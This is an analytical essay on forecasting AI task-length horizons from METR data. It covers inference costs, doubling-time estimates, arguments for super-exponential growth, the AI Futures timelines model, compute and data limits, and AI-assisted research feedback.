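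An AI Futures Project forecaster believes that a large majority of the relevant recent gains did not come from spending more on inference. The main example is GPT-4o, whose performance curve stays flat as inference spending rises. GPT-5 offers little or no cost advantage over GPT-4o on tasks of about 10 minutes, but on two-hour tasks no realistic amount of spending brings GPT-4o up to GPT-5's level. An exchange rate between training and inference compute that holds on easy questions can therefore fail completely on longer tasks. The forecaster also notes that Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5 to reach high scores on SWE-bench Verified, at up to 1.7 times the cost per token.

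Both sides can be right because they address different questions. GPT-5 may need long outputs to reach its full horizon, as Ord's argument suggests, even though GPT-4o couldn't have reached that horizon with outputs of any length. For forecasts, it matters more whether AI work is getting more expensive relative to human work. Longer tasks take more tokens, but this is no obstacle if the cost rises only in proportion to the time a person would need.

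Another Redwood Research post estimates that successful runs by current frontier models, on tasks at their 50% horizon, cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, and that this ratio has not increased as models improved. For a two-hour task that would cost $200 in wages, a successful run would cost about $6. Including failed runs would raise the cost per success to about $12, since half of runs fail, assuming that failed runs cost the same and could be identified for free. In practice, checking the work may cost more than the tokens.

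Ord has argued that the hourly cost of some models is approaching that of people. This may partly be because he measures the cost of reaching a model's longest possible horizon, which is far higher than the cost of an average successful run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so a gain that is expensive at first may soon be affordable. If that cost fell tenfold a year, for example, the decline would offset a 30-fold increase in tokens in about 18 months.

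Ord's case is therefore strong for the move from ordinary models to the first reasoning models, but much weaker for the later growth in horizons. The constant cost ratio means developers did not achieve that later growth by spending ever more relative to human wages.

### A one-time gain or a faster trend

The 3% ratio also limits how much developers could lengthen the horizon by spending more on inference. Raising the cost of AI work to that of human labour would allow 33 times as much inference compute. If the horizon doubles with every eightfold increase in compute, it would become 3.2 times as long, equal to about six months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. At the faster rate from the AIME charts, it would become about 8 times as long, equal to 11 months of progress. Developers can make this gain only once, unless models keep getting cheaper.

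Such a gain looks like a faster trend while it is under way. Suppose horizons double every seven months when the ratio of AI spending to human cost is constant, and developers then raise that ratio fourfold a year for two years. If doubling the horizon takes eight times the compute, the doubling time would fall to five months during those two years. When the ratio stopped rising, the doubling time would return to seven months, with the horizon 2.5 times as long as it would otherwise have been.

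If Redwood Research's constant ratio is right, rising spending of this kind can't explain the recent acceleration, though the growth of reinforcement learning from a small base still could. At the rough rate of one doubling of the horizon per tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, raising that compute tenfold a year adds one doubling a year. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about 4.4 months for as long as that growth continued.

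## Whether steady growth in inputs gives exponential or faster growth in task length

METR's estimate of the task horizon's doubling time is shorter when the data start later. The table shows the estimates METR published in January 2026, when it enlarged its task suite, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
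|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

If growth had been exponential in calendar time, every starting date would give about the same doubling time. Later starting dates give shorter ones, so taken at face value, the horizon has grown faster than exponentially. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and 11 of those were state of the art at release, so the trend since 2024 depends on fewer than 11 points.

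Later estimates of the doubling time are a little longer than 89 days. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, after METR's revision and new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, or 3.6 months per doubling, which matches the latest figure from The Information. In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

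If each doubling since January had taken 10% less time than the one before, starting from 89 days, the doubling time would have been under two months by November. None of the later figures is close to that, but they are averages over a period, which partly hide any change.

All of these trends depend on a small number of long tasks. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs a good number of tasks that are longer than the horizon and that the model often fails. By January its suite had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, which is why METR later added a warning to its tracker about values above 16 hours. An upward bend in the curve would be easiest to recognise at those lengths, but that is where the suite gave forecasters the least information.

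Shorter tasks were scarce too. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that the best models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours but on none of the six between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. Those failures lowered its fitted horizon to 59 minutes. The topics are public, so a developer could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper agreed in the comments that the number and selection of tasks was among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

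### What could have shortened the doubling time

In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, the growth rate of the horizon is its elasticity multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. A shorter doubling time could therefore come from a single jump in the elasticity, for instance when developers began training models to reason. The elasticity could also rise gradually as horizons get longer, so that each doubling takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. Or effective compute could have grown faster while the elasticity stayed constant.

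These explanations lead to different forecasts. After a single jump, the horizon grows exponentially at the new rate. If the elasticity keeps rising, growth keeps speeding up even when inputs grow steadily. If faster-growing inputs are responsible, the pace will last only as long as developers can keep increasing inputs that quickly.

It is hard to tell from past estimates whether the doubling time for task length fell suddenly or gradually. METR's estimates rise from about two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or 14.4 doublings in seven years. A doubling time of seven months until about April 2024 and four months afterwards would produce that total. So would a smooth curve on which each doubling takes about 4.5% less time than the one before, with the doubling time falling from nearly eight months in 2019 to four in 2026. The two curves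 never differ by more than a factor of 1.7. METR's 95% interval for one version of GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes, so measurement error could easily hide the difference.

METR found that an exponential fit the horizon of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. But most of the faster growth came right at the end of that period or later.

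Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful comparison on newer data. It tested eight curves on four measures of capability, mostly with data from 2023 onward. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier results and scored its predictions of later ones, mainly over the following six months. It then added one more result to the fit and repeated the test. For METR's data, Epoch fitted the curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth.

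Progress accelerated on three of the four measures: METR's horizon, Epoch's general capability index and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The success of the two lines is only weak evidence for a jump rather than a gradual change, because several curves that bend upwards also predicted well.

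The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and a single straight line fit it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a format that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. The lack of acceleration suggests that the faster trend depends on what developers train for, although Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

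In an 11-week investigation, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with such an index, 1.9 times the pace would cut a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months.

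Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the frontier. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a company's spending on experiments and staff can grow faster while its training runs grow at the same rate as before. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

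Even with exact figures for training compute, we couldn't distinguish a rising elasticity from faster algorithmic progress, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred the rate of algorithmic progress from the horizons. Any unexplained growth in the horizon therefore counts as better algorithms. The comparison within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families avoids this problem, and a falling elasticity fit those models slightly better than a constant one. For steady exponential growth in effective compute to give super-exponential growth in task length, the elasticity would have to rise. But those models' horizons were too short to show how the elasticity changes at longer horizons.

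Naam also argues that progress on real research tasks has been much slower than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks suggest faster progress. Between March and October, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's slope $\beta$ is 1, the horizon grew by the same factors, doubling every 3.8 to 4.6 months. That rate is close to METR's recent trend, though the horizon itself is far shorter, and there is no sign of growth faster than that trend.

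### Whether the logarithmic scale creates the trend

METR fits a curve to success against the logarithm of task length, then plots the resulting horizons on a logarithmic axis. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that this produces an exponential trend "almost tautologically". It calculates horizons using only each model's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7. The trend is still exponential, even without information about which tasks each model passed.

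A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the choice of curve doesn't matter much. Replacing METR's logistic curve with a straight line in log time, which fits some models very badly, still gave exponential growth. Another reader estimated the success rate at each length using only tasks of similar length, without fitting an overall curve, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The employee said the trend is exponential because the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on these tasks have risen roughly linearly over time.

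However, an evenly spread suite doesn't force scores to rise linearly. Suppose the suite has one task at each length of 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on, and a model's horizon starts at one hour. If the horizon grew by one hour every four months, it would take 4 months to reach the two-hour task, another 8 to reach the four-hour task and another 16 to reach the eight-hour task, so the raw score would rise more and more slowly. The score rises steadily only if the horizon grows exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian likewise note that fitting the horizons doesn't involve release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, which they don't dispute.

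The stronger objection is about what a doubling means. A commenter noted that o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. A chart of those scores would show modest progress, while the time horizon roughly tripled from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5. The METR author replied that the suite deliberately spans a wide range of task lengths and that the research had shown how success falls as tasks take humans longer. The author also argued that a logarithmic scale is natural. If a task at each level of complexity consists of several tasks from the level below, as a shopping trip consists of driving, shopping and driving back, then each step up in complexity multiplies the time.

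That is a good reason to expect exponential growth, but it doesn't imply that doubling the horizon doubles usefulness. The same author guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2. People would need to intervene half as often, but they would have more unfamiliar code to understand each time.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI models as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, which could also make growth appear to accelerate. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so some of the faster growth in the table may come from the tasks rather than from faster improvement in the models.

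The flat stretch can't explain growth at longer lengths. On METR's newer estimates, the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every three months. Even if the true value for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval Cotra gives, each doubling took nearly five months, still faster than the seven-month trend.

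### Why each doubling might get easier

The main conceptual case for super-exponential growth is that long tasks share skills. An agent that can work for a month without supervision must know how to plan, keep notes, check its work and recover from mistakes. A two-month project requires the same skills, while going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may require new ones. If each doubling requires fewer new skills than the last, it should take a smaller increase in effective compute.

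Suppose the first doubling of task length requires 20 new skills and each later doubling requires 10% fewer than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then require only 200 skills in total. There would be no limit on the length of tasks that a model with those 200 skills could complete, and a developer could train it with a finite amount of effective compute.

A related argument considers a system that is better than people at everything. It would be better at projects of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A power law in effective compute gives a finite horizon for any finite amount of compute. If such a system can be built with finite compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than a power law.

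We can't tell from this second argument when the bend comes. The horizon could follow a power law up to tasks that take ten years and bend only after that, too late to affect most forecasts about automating research. The argument from shared skills is more useful for forecasting because it applies to the doublings that developers are working on now.

Hilton doubts that such skills make much difference. In his account, the hardest subtask decides the outcome, so an agent has to learn to do harder subtasks but has nothing extra to learn about length itself. Many of these skills are also useful in short tasks. A model debugging a program for an hour already has to keep track of what it has tried, so it may have gained much of the benefit before it reaches month-long projects.

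The record of past doublings gives little support for either view. Reinforcement learning may have taught reasoning models general skills such as checking their work. If so, the gain may have been a one-time one, but the argument requires new savings at every doubling.

### A fixed error rate keeps the horizon finite

Even a system better than people has a finite horizon if it makes errors at a constant rate per step. At an error rate of one in a million, the 50% horizon is about 693,000 steps. The horizon grows without limit only as the error rate approaches zero, as it would if per-step accuracy rose in a straight line to 100%.

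More generally, let $\lambda(t)$ be the hazard of a fatal error after $t$ hours of human work. The 50% horizon is infinite only if

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda(t)\,dt \leq \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

An infinite horizon requires the total risk over an endless task to be finite. A falling hazard doesn't guarantee this. In Hamilton's Weibull curves, the hazard falls when $k$ is below 1, but the total risk still grows without limit, so the horizon stays finite.

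Suppose instead that the hazard falls faster, as $\lambda_0/(1+t/10)^2$, because the agent builds up tests and notes that make later work safer. The total hazard over unlimited time is then $10\lambda_0$. With an initial hazard of 10% per hour, the 50% horizon is 23 hours. At 8% it is 65 hours, at 7% about 1,000 hours, and below 6.9% it is infinite. Modest reductions in the initial hazard can therefore make the horizon grow without limit, even if the agent gains no special skill for each new length.

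This mechanism would greatly strengthen the case for super-exponential growth. But Zhao's analysis of repeated attempts found no model whose hazard clearly fell during a task, so the agents METR has tested don't seem close to an infinite horizon.

An AI system could outperform people at every task length and still not have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate could eventually fall below 50%, as people's does. People's horizon is about 1.5 hours in METR's data, though this figure probably understates what motivated people can do, especially in teams that can replace a member or repeat failed work.

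Forecasters could instead define the horizon as the length beyond which people succeed more often than the AI model. A system better than people at every length would then have an infinite horizon. If the Weibull $k$ is 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for people, a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would match people at about 340 hours, and each doubling of its 50% horizon would multiply the matching length by six. This relative horizon would still grow exponentially, but faster than METR's. It becomes infinite if AI's success curve becomes as shallow as the human one. Both curves are very uncertain at hundreds of hours, so these numbers only illustrate how much the definition affects the result.

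### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, allows for easier doublings in its model of when developers will have an "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model's original version, the forecasters choose the horizon such a system would need, and the model calculates the effective compute required to reach it.

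A parameter $d$ sets how much easier or harder each doubling of task length is than the last. If the first doubling requires multiplying effective compute by $m$, the next requires $m^{d}$, then $m^{d^2}$, and so on. If $d=1$, every doubling requires the same factor, so task length follows a power law in effective compute. If $d$ is below 1, each doubling requires a smaller factor than the last, so task length grows super-exponentially in effective compute. If $d$ is above 1, each doubling requires a larger factor.

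If $m$ is 4.6, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, seven doublings of task length require about 44,000 times as much effective compute when $d=1$ and about 2,900 times as much when $d=0.9$. At $d=0.9$, even an unlimited number of doublings would require only about four million times as much.

If effective compute grows by a constant factor every month, the same parameter also applies to calendar time. With a first doubling that takes $T$ months, the time for $N$ doublings is

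$$T + Td + Td^2 + \dots + Td^{N-1} = T\,\frac{1-d^N}{1-d}$$

For example, going from a horizon of 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes seven doublings. At four months each, that is 28 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 21 months. The seventh doubling then takes about two months, and if the pattern continued, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. With a 5% reduction, close to what a smooth curve through METR's record implies, reaching 2,000 hours takes 24 months.

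The choice of $d$ makes little difference over the first few doublings, but it determines whether a much longer horizon takes years or only months more. Kokotajlo reports, with colleagues, that he lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The table shows how many months it would take to reach different 80% horizons, starting from the four hours Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview and assuming the first doubling takes four months and a working year has 2,000 hours.

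| 80% horizon required | Doublings | $d=1$ | $d=0.95$ | $d=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 9.0 | 36 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| 3 working years | 10.6 | 42 months | 33 months | 27 months |
| 100 working years | 15.6 | 62 months | 44 months | 32 months |

Raising the required horizon from one year to a hundred delays the result by only eight months at $d=0.9$, but by over two years at $d=1$. Someone confident in strongly super-exponential growth can therefore give a narrow range of dates even if they are very unsure which horizon is required.

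A dispute over the group's earlier model involved the same mathematics. In *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected to the model's super-exponential case, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. On such a curve, the horizon must become infinite within ten times the length of the first doubling, and the starting horizon hardly affects the date. With a first doubling of four months, an AI model with a one-second horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 36 months, only 15 months later than one starting at 16 hours. At a constant four months per doubling, the model starting at one second would need seven and a half years.

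This is a serious weakness, because data about current horizons should matter more than that. titotal also objected that the authors had not shown that their curve matched past data, and that general reasons to expect super-exponential growth didn't justify their particular formula. The authors accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but they still defended the super-exponential case on conceptual grounds, including the argument that a system that is capable enough could handle tasks of any length.

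titotal's criticism of the formula is convincing. The shared-skills argument could justify a $d$ somewhat below 1, but not 0.9 in particular, and the value matters a great deal. Later results also give some reason to doubt the faster versions. According to Naam, the fast scenario in AI 2027 had models completing tasks of several months by now on a METR-style scale. The latest reports put the 50% horizon at about one working week, and the 80% horizon is shorter.

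The AI Futures model, which replaced the earlier one at the end of 2025, ties $d$ to effective compute instead of calendar time. Slower growth in inputs would therefore delay the doublings even when each takes less compute than the last. The model's forecasts still depend heavily on $d$. When a reader set $d$ to 1, the predicted date for the automated coder moved to 2042, whereas Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 when the model came out and mid-2028 by April 2026.

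If the doubling time stayed at four months, AI systems would reach even a 100-year horizon by 2031, so $d$ alone probably doesn't account for the whole delay. If the automated coder arrives later, more of the work happens after compute growth has slowed, and developers get less help from AI research in the meantime. A small change in how hard each doubling is can therefore have a much larger effect on the final date.

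By August 2026 the forecasters themselves considered this a major weakness. Lifland and colleagues wrote that people strongly disagree about how super-exponentially the horizon should grow with effective compute, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They also weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

They therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required. One extrapolates revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If engineers work $u$ times as fast with AI, the forecasters estimate the doubling time of $u-1$ and extend the trend to the speed-up they expect from an automated coder. This avoids choosing a required horizon, but it relies on productivity estimates, which are hard to check, instead of measured success on tasks. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines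 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved their forecasts considerably earlier because of METR's findings at Anthropic, not a new estimate of $d$.

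## Forecasts when growth in inputs slows or AI speeds up research

Extending the trend in task length assumes that inputs will keep growing as they have. To see what happens if they don't, Whitfill and colleagues replaced the past growth of compute with OpenAI's own spending plans, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In their theory, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to that of compute, so

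$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

The plans ran to 2030. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that computation per dollar would increase as quickly as it had from 2018 to 2025. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then slows. Its models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies.

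### Why harder milestones slip more

A slowdown delays only the doublings that come after it. If the growth rate is divided by $r$ at date $T$, a milestone that the old trend would have reached at a later date $t$ slips by

$$(r-1)(t-T)$$

If growth falls to a quarter of its earlier rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 is delayed by three years, and one due at the start of 2030 is delayed by six.

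The same reasoning explains the longer delay at 80% success. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it trails by 2.3 doublings, or 16 months. In this example, those 16 months fall after the slowdown and add four years to the delay. Whitfill and colleagues project delays that differ by about three years between the two success rates.

Diminishing returns to compute make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues repeated the projection with an elasticity that falls as compute grows, a one-week horizon at 50% success arrived seven years late instead of two. Each doubling of the horizon then takes a larger increase in compute than the last, so more of the compute growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. If each doubling is easier than the last, as in the faster versions of the AI Futures model, the same slowdown causes a shorter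 delay.

Progress before the slowdown matters just as much. In the example above, being one year ahead of the trend in 2028 means reaching every later milestone four years sooner.

### The projection against events since 2025

Spending on compute hasn't slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its growth in November 2026 at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a dollar buys 1.36 times as much computation each year, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, OpenAI's compute is growing about fourfold a year, which is compatible with the projection's lack of a slowdown before 2028.

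Horizons, however, are ahead of the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. Starting from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 13 hours in November 2026. According to the latest reports, the horizon is already a working week, roughly 11 months ahead of that trend. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success around the middle of 2027, too early for a slowdown in 2028 to delay it.

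Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks with 80% success in April 2026. Task length would have to double 5.4 more times to reach a working month. If each doubling takes four months, models would get there in early 2028, about when compute growth slows under OpenAI's 2025 plans.

The faster growth also casts doubt on the theory behind the projection, because Whitfill and colleagues derived their result from two constant growth rates, and horizons have grown faster since reasoning models arrived. A forecast based only on compute would have missed the nearly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to training compute. Such a forecast could also miss a later speedup or slowdown.

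A slowdown could still delay AI systems' progress on real work by years. Naam calculates that the task length at 80% success is 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal research tasks. Reaching a working month would take 9.3 more doublings, which would last until late 2029 even if each took four months. If growth slowed at the start of 2028 to a quarter of that rate, the date would slip by more than five years.

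### When one fast-growing input slows

The input behind the recent acceleration may slow before total compute does. Suppose the horizon follows a single input by a power law and that input's yearly growth factor falls from $g_1$ to $g_2$. The doubling time changes from $d_1$ to

$$d_2 = d_1\,\frac{\ln g_1}{\ln g_2}$$

The exponent cancels out, so we don't need to know it. If the input has been growing tenfold a year and the horizon has been doubling every four months, slowing input growth to fourfold a year lengthens the doubling time to about 6.6 months. Slowing it further to 1.5-fold a year, a rough figure for better hardware on a constant budget, lengthens the doubling time to 23 months.

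Growth in reinforcement-learning compute could plausibly slow in this way. Ord expects cheap gains to end once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training. After that point, its compute can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

Suppose the tenfold growth lasts one more year, fourfold growth lasts two years after that, and 1.5-fold growth follows. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, models reach a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) in 30 months instead of 23. They reach a horizon of 100 working years in almost 14 years instead of four.

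This example leaves out better algorithms. If they multiply the input by a further factor of three every year, regardless of compute growth, the doubling time rises from 4 months to only 5.5 and then 9 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute. In the theory of Whitfill and colleagues it does, because developers need compute to test new ideas.

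### Whether growth in compute will slow

In *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times*, Epoch AI argues that investors could in theory pay for several more orders of magnitude of compute, but will invest in stages because returns are uncertain. At each stage, they build, deploy products and look at the revenue before deciding on the next investment. Larger projects take longer from start to deployment, so each stage lasts longer than the one before.

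Suppose a developer increases its compute tenfold in each stage and waits for the results before starting the next. If the first stage takes two years, the second three and the third four, compute grows 3.2-fold a year at first, then 2.2-fold, then 1.8-fold. Yearly growth falls even though investors are no less willing to pay for the next tenfold increase.

Developers will also find it harder to keep lengthening their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, training runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

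Longer training runs have contributed about a third of total scaling since 2018. If that contribution ended and nothing replaced it, a seven-month doubling time would rise to about 10.5 months under the proportional theory. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, if they can buy and power them.

The evidence on chips is mixed. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an older projection from Epoch AI, estimated that chip production would allow a training run of about $9\times10^{29}$ operations by 2030. That is 45,000 times GPT-4's training compute, or 4.6-fold growth a year. Even the low end of the estimate, 5,000 times GPT-4's compute, would allow 3.4-fold growth a year.

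Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports slower growth in more recent sales, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If a developer's compute grew fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, its share of the supply would grow 1.6-fold a year. Starting with a tenth of the world's supply, it would need all of it in about five years. If its compute grew only 2.5-fold a year instead, a seven-month doubling time for task length would become 10.6 months. But supply can also jump, as it did when Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, between the second and third quarters of 2026.

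Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies excluding Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But compute costs can't grow faster than the economy forever.

Local opposition may limit data-centre construction sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about two years of Anthropic's compute spending at its current rate.

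Developers could also slow down deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A one-month pause in all development would delay later milestones by about a month, whereas an agreement to halve compute growth would delay distant ones by years. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Amodei made his appeal while METR was still investigating Anthropic. METR found that the company's development had sped up.

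None of this makes a slowdown in the next year especially likely. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would be major limits over the following 12 months. METR wasn't confident in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. A slowdown around 2028 seems more plausible, since long construction times and the limit on training length would both have taken effect by then.

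### How long the text will last

The stock of text also limits pre-training. The Chinchilla results suggested about 20 training tokens per parameter, which means a run of $4\times10^{27}$ operations would need about 115 trillion tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that sparse models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, may do best with about 240 tokens per active parameter. The same run would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than the estimated 240 trillion that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held before 2023.

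Developers can repeat data up to about five times without losing much, so Common Crawl could yield 1,200 trillion training tokens. Because the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, that is enough for nine times as much compute, or about 19 months of fourfold annual growth. If a run of this size took place in 2026, developers would run out of text in 2028. Much of the archive is also too low in quality to train on.

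Epoch AI's older estimate was higher, at about 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web, with 50% growth projected by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available. Running out of text wouldn't stop progress abruptly, because in the Chinchilla formula larger models would still reduce the loss from limited model size while the loss from limited data stayed fixed.

Reinforcement learning relies less on existing text, because a model can generate new attempts at any task that a program can check. A shortage of text would therefore probably slow progress in programming and mathematics less than in fields where practice is hard to automate. METR's horizon, which mostly covers software tasks, could keep growing quickly while horizons in other fields grew more slowly.

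### AI labour as an input to research

The case for faster growth starts from the premise that experimental compute is not the only input to algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume it is. Their assumption excludes what they call a software-only singularity, so their forecasts apply only if compute remains the main bottleneck, or until such a singularity begins.

In an appendix, they add human labour $L$. The growth rate of the horizon becomes

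$$g_Y = \gamma\left[\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\phi}(1-\alpha)\right)g_R + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,\alpha\,g_L\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is labour's share in producing new ideas, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research and development compute and $g_L$ is that of labour. For OpenAI they take $\alpha$ as 0.67 and $\lambda/\phi$ as 0.95, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

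The difference is small partly because staff grows slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grows two- to threefold a year. If staff tripled and compute quadrupled each year, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only 36%.

AI labour could grow much faster than staff. The table shows the doubling time of the horizon in months, calculated using the same formula with an elasticity of 0.454 and counting AI systems as additional researchers. Slowing from fourfold to twofold growth halves the rate on a logarithmic scale.

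| Yearly growth in research labour, human and AI | Compute grows 4-fold | Compute grows 2-fold | Compute grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8.6 | 15.1 | 22.0 |
| 3-fold | 7.3 | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| 10-fold | 5.6 | 7.7 | 9.2 |

If effective research labour grew tenfold a year, that growth would more than cancel the effect of halving compute growth. But in the formula, a 1% increase in labour always has the same effect, however scarce compute is. If researchers don't have enough compute to test their ideas, adding more researchers soon stops helping, and the bottom row is too optimistic. AI systems that do research also need compute to run, so their number can't grow entirely independently of it.

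We don't know how easily labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this from price differences, which they describe as inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes compute as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion but does not find it convincing. The paper, which describes itself as a rough research note, concludes that progress has a good chance of accelerating without extra hardware.

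Another obstacle would remain even if AI systems needed no experiments to find better algorithms. Many past improvements helped much more at large scale than at small scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

$$C = \min(A,T)\cdot T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. The dependence on scale may partly reflect developers' priorities, though. While compute was growing quickly, they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well in large runs. If it stopped growing, they might find other kinds.

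### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI systems can speed up research without starting an acceleration that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term self-sustaining acceleration for growth in AI capabilities that keeps getting faster even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Whether it happens depends on the product of three quantities:

1. how much extra research effort increases algorithmic progress, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find;
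2. how much more capable AI increases research effort;
3. how much better algorithms increase AI capability.

If the product is above one, progress speeds up by itself. If it is below one, progress slows unless developers keep adding inputs.

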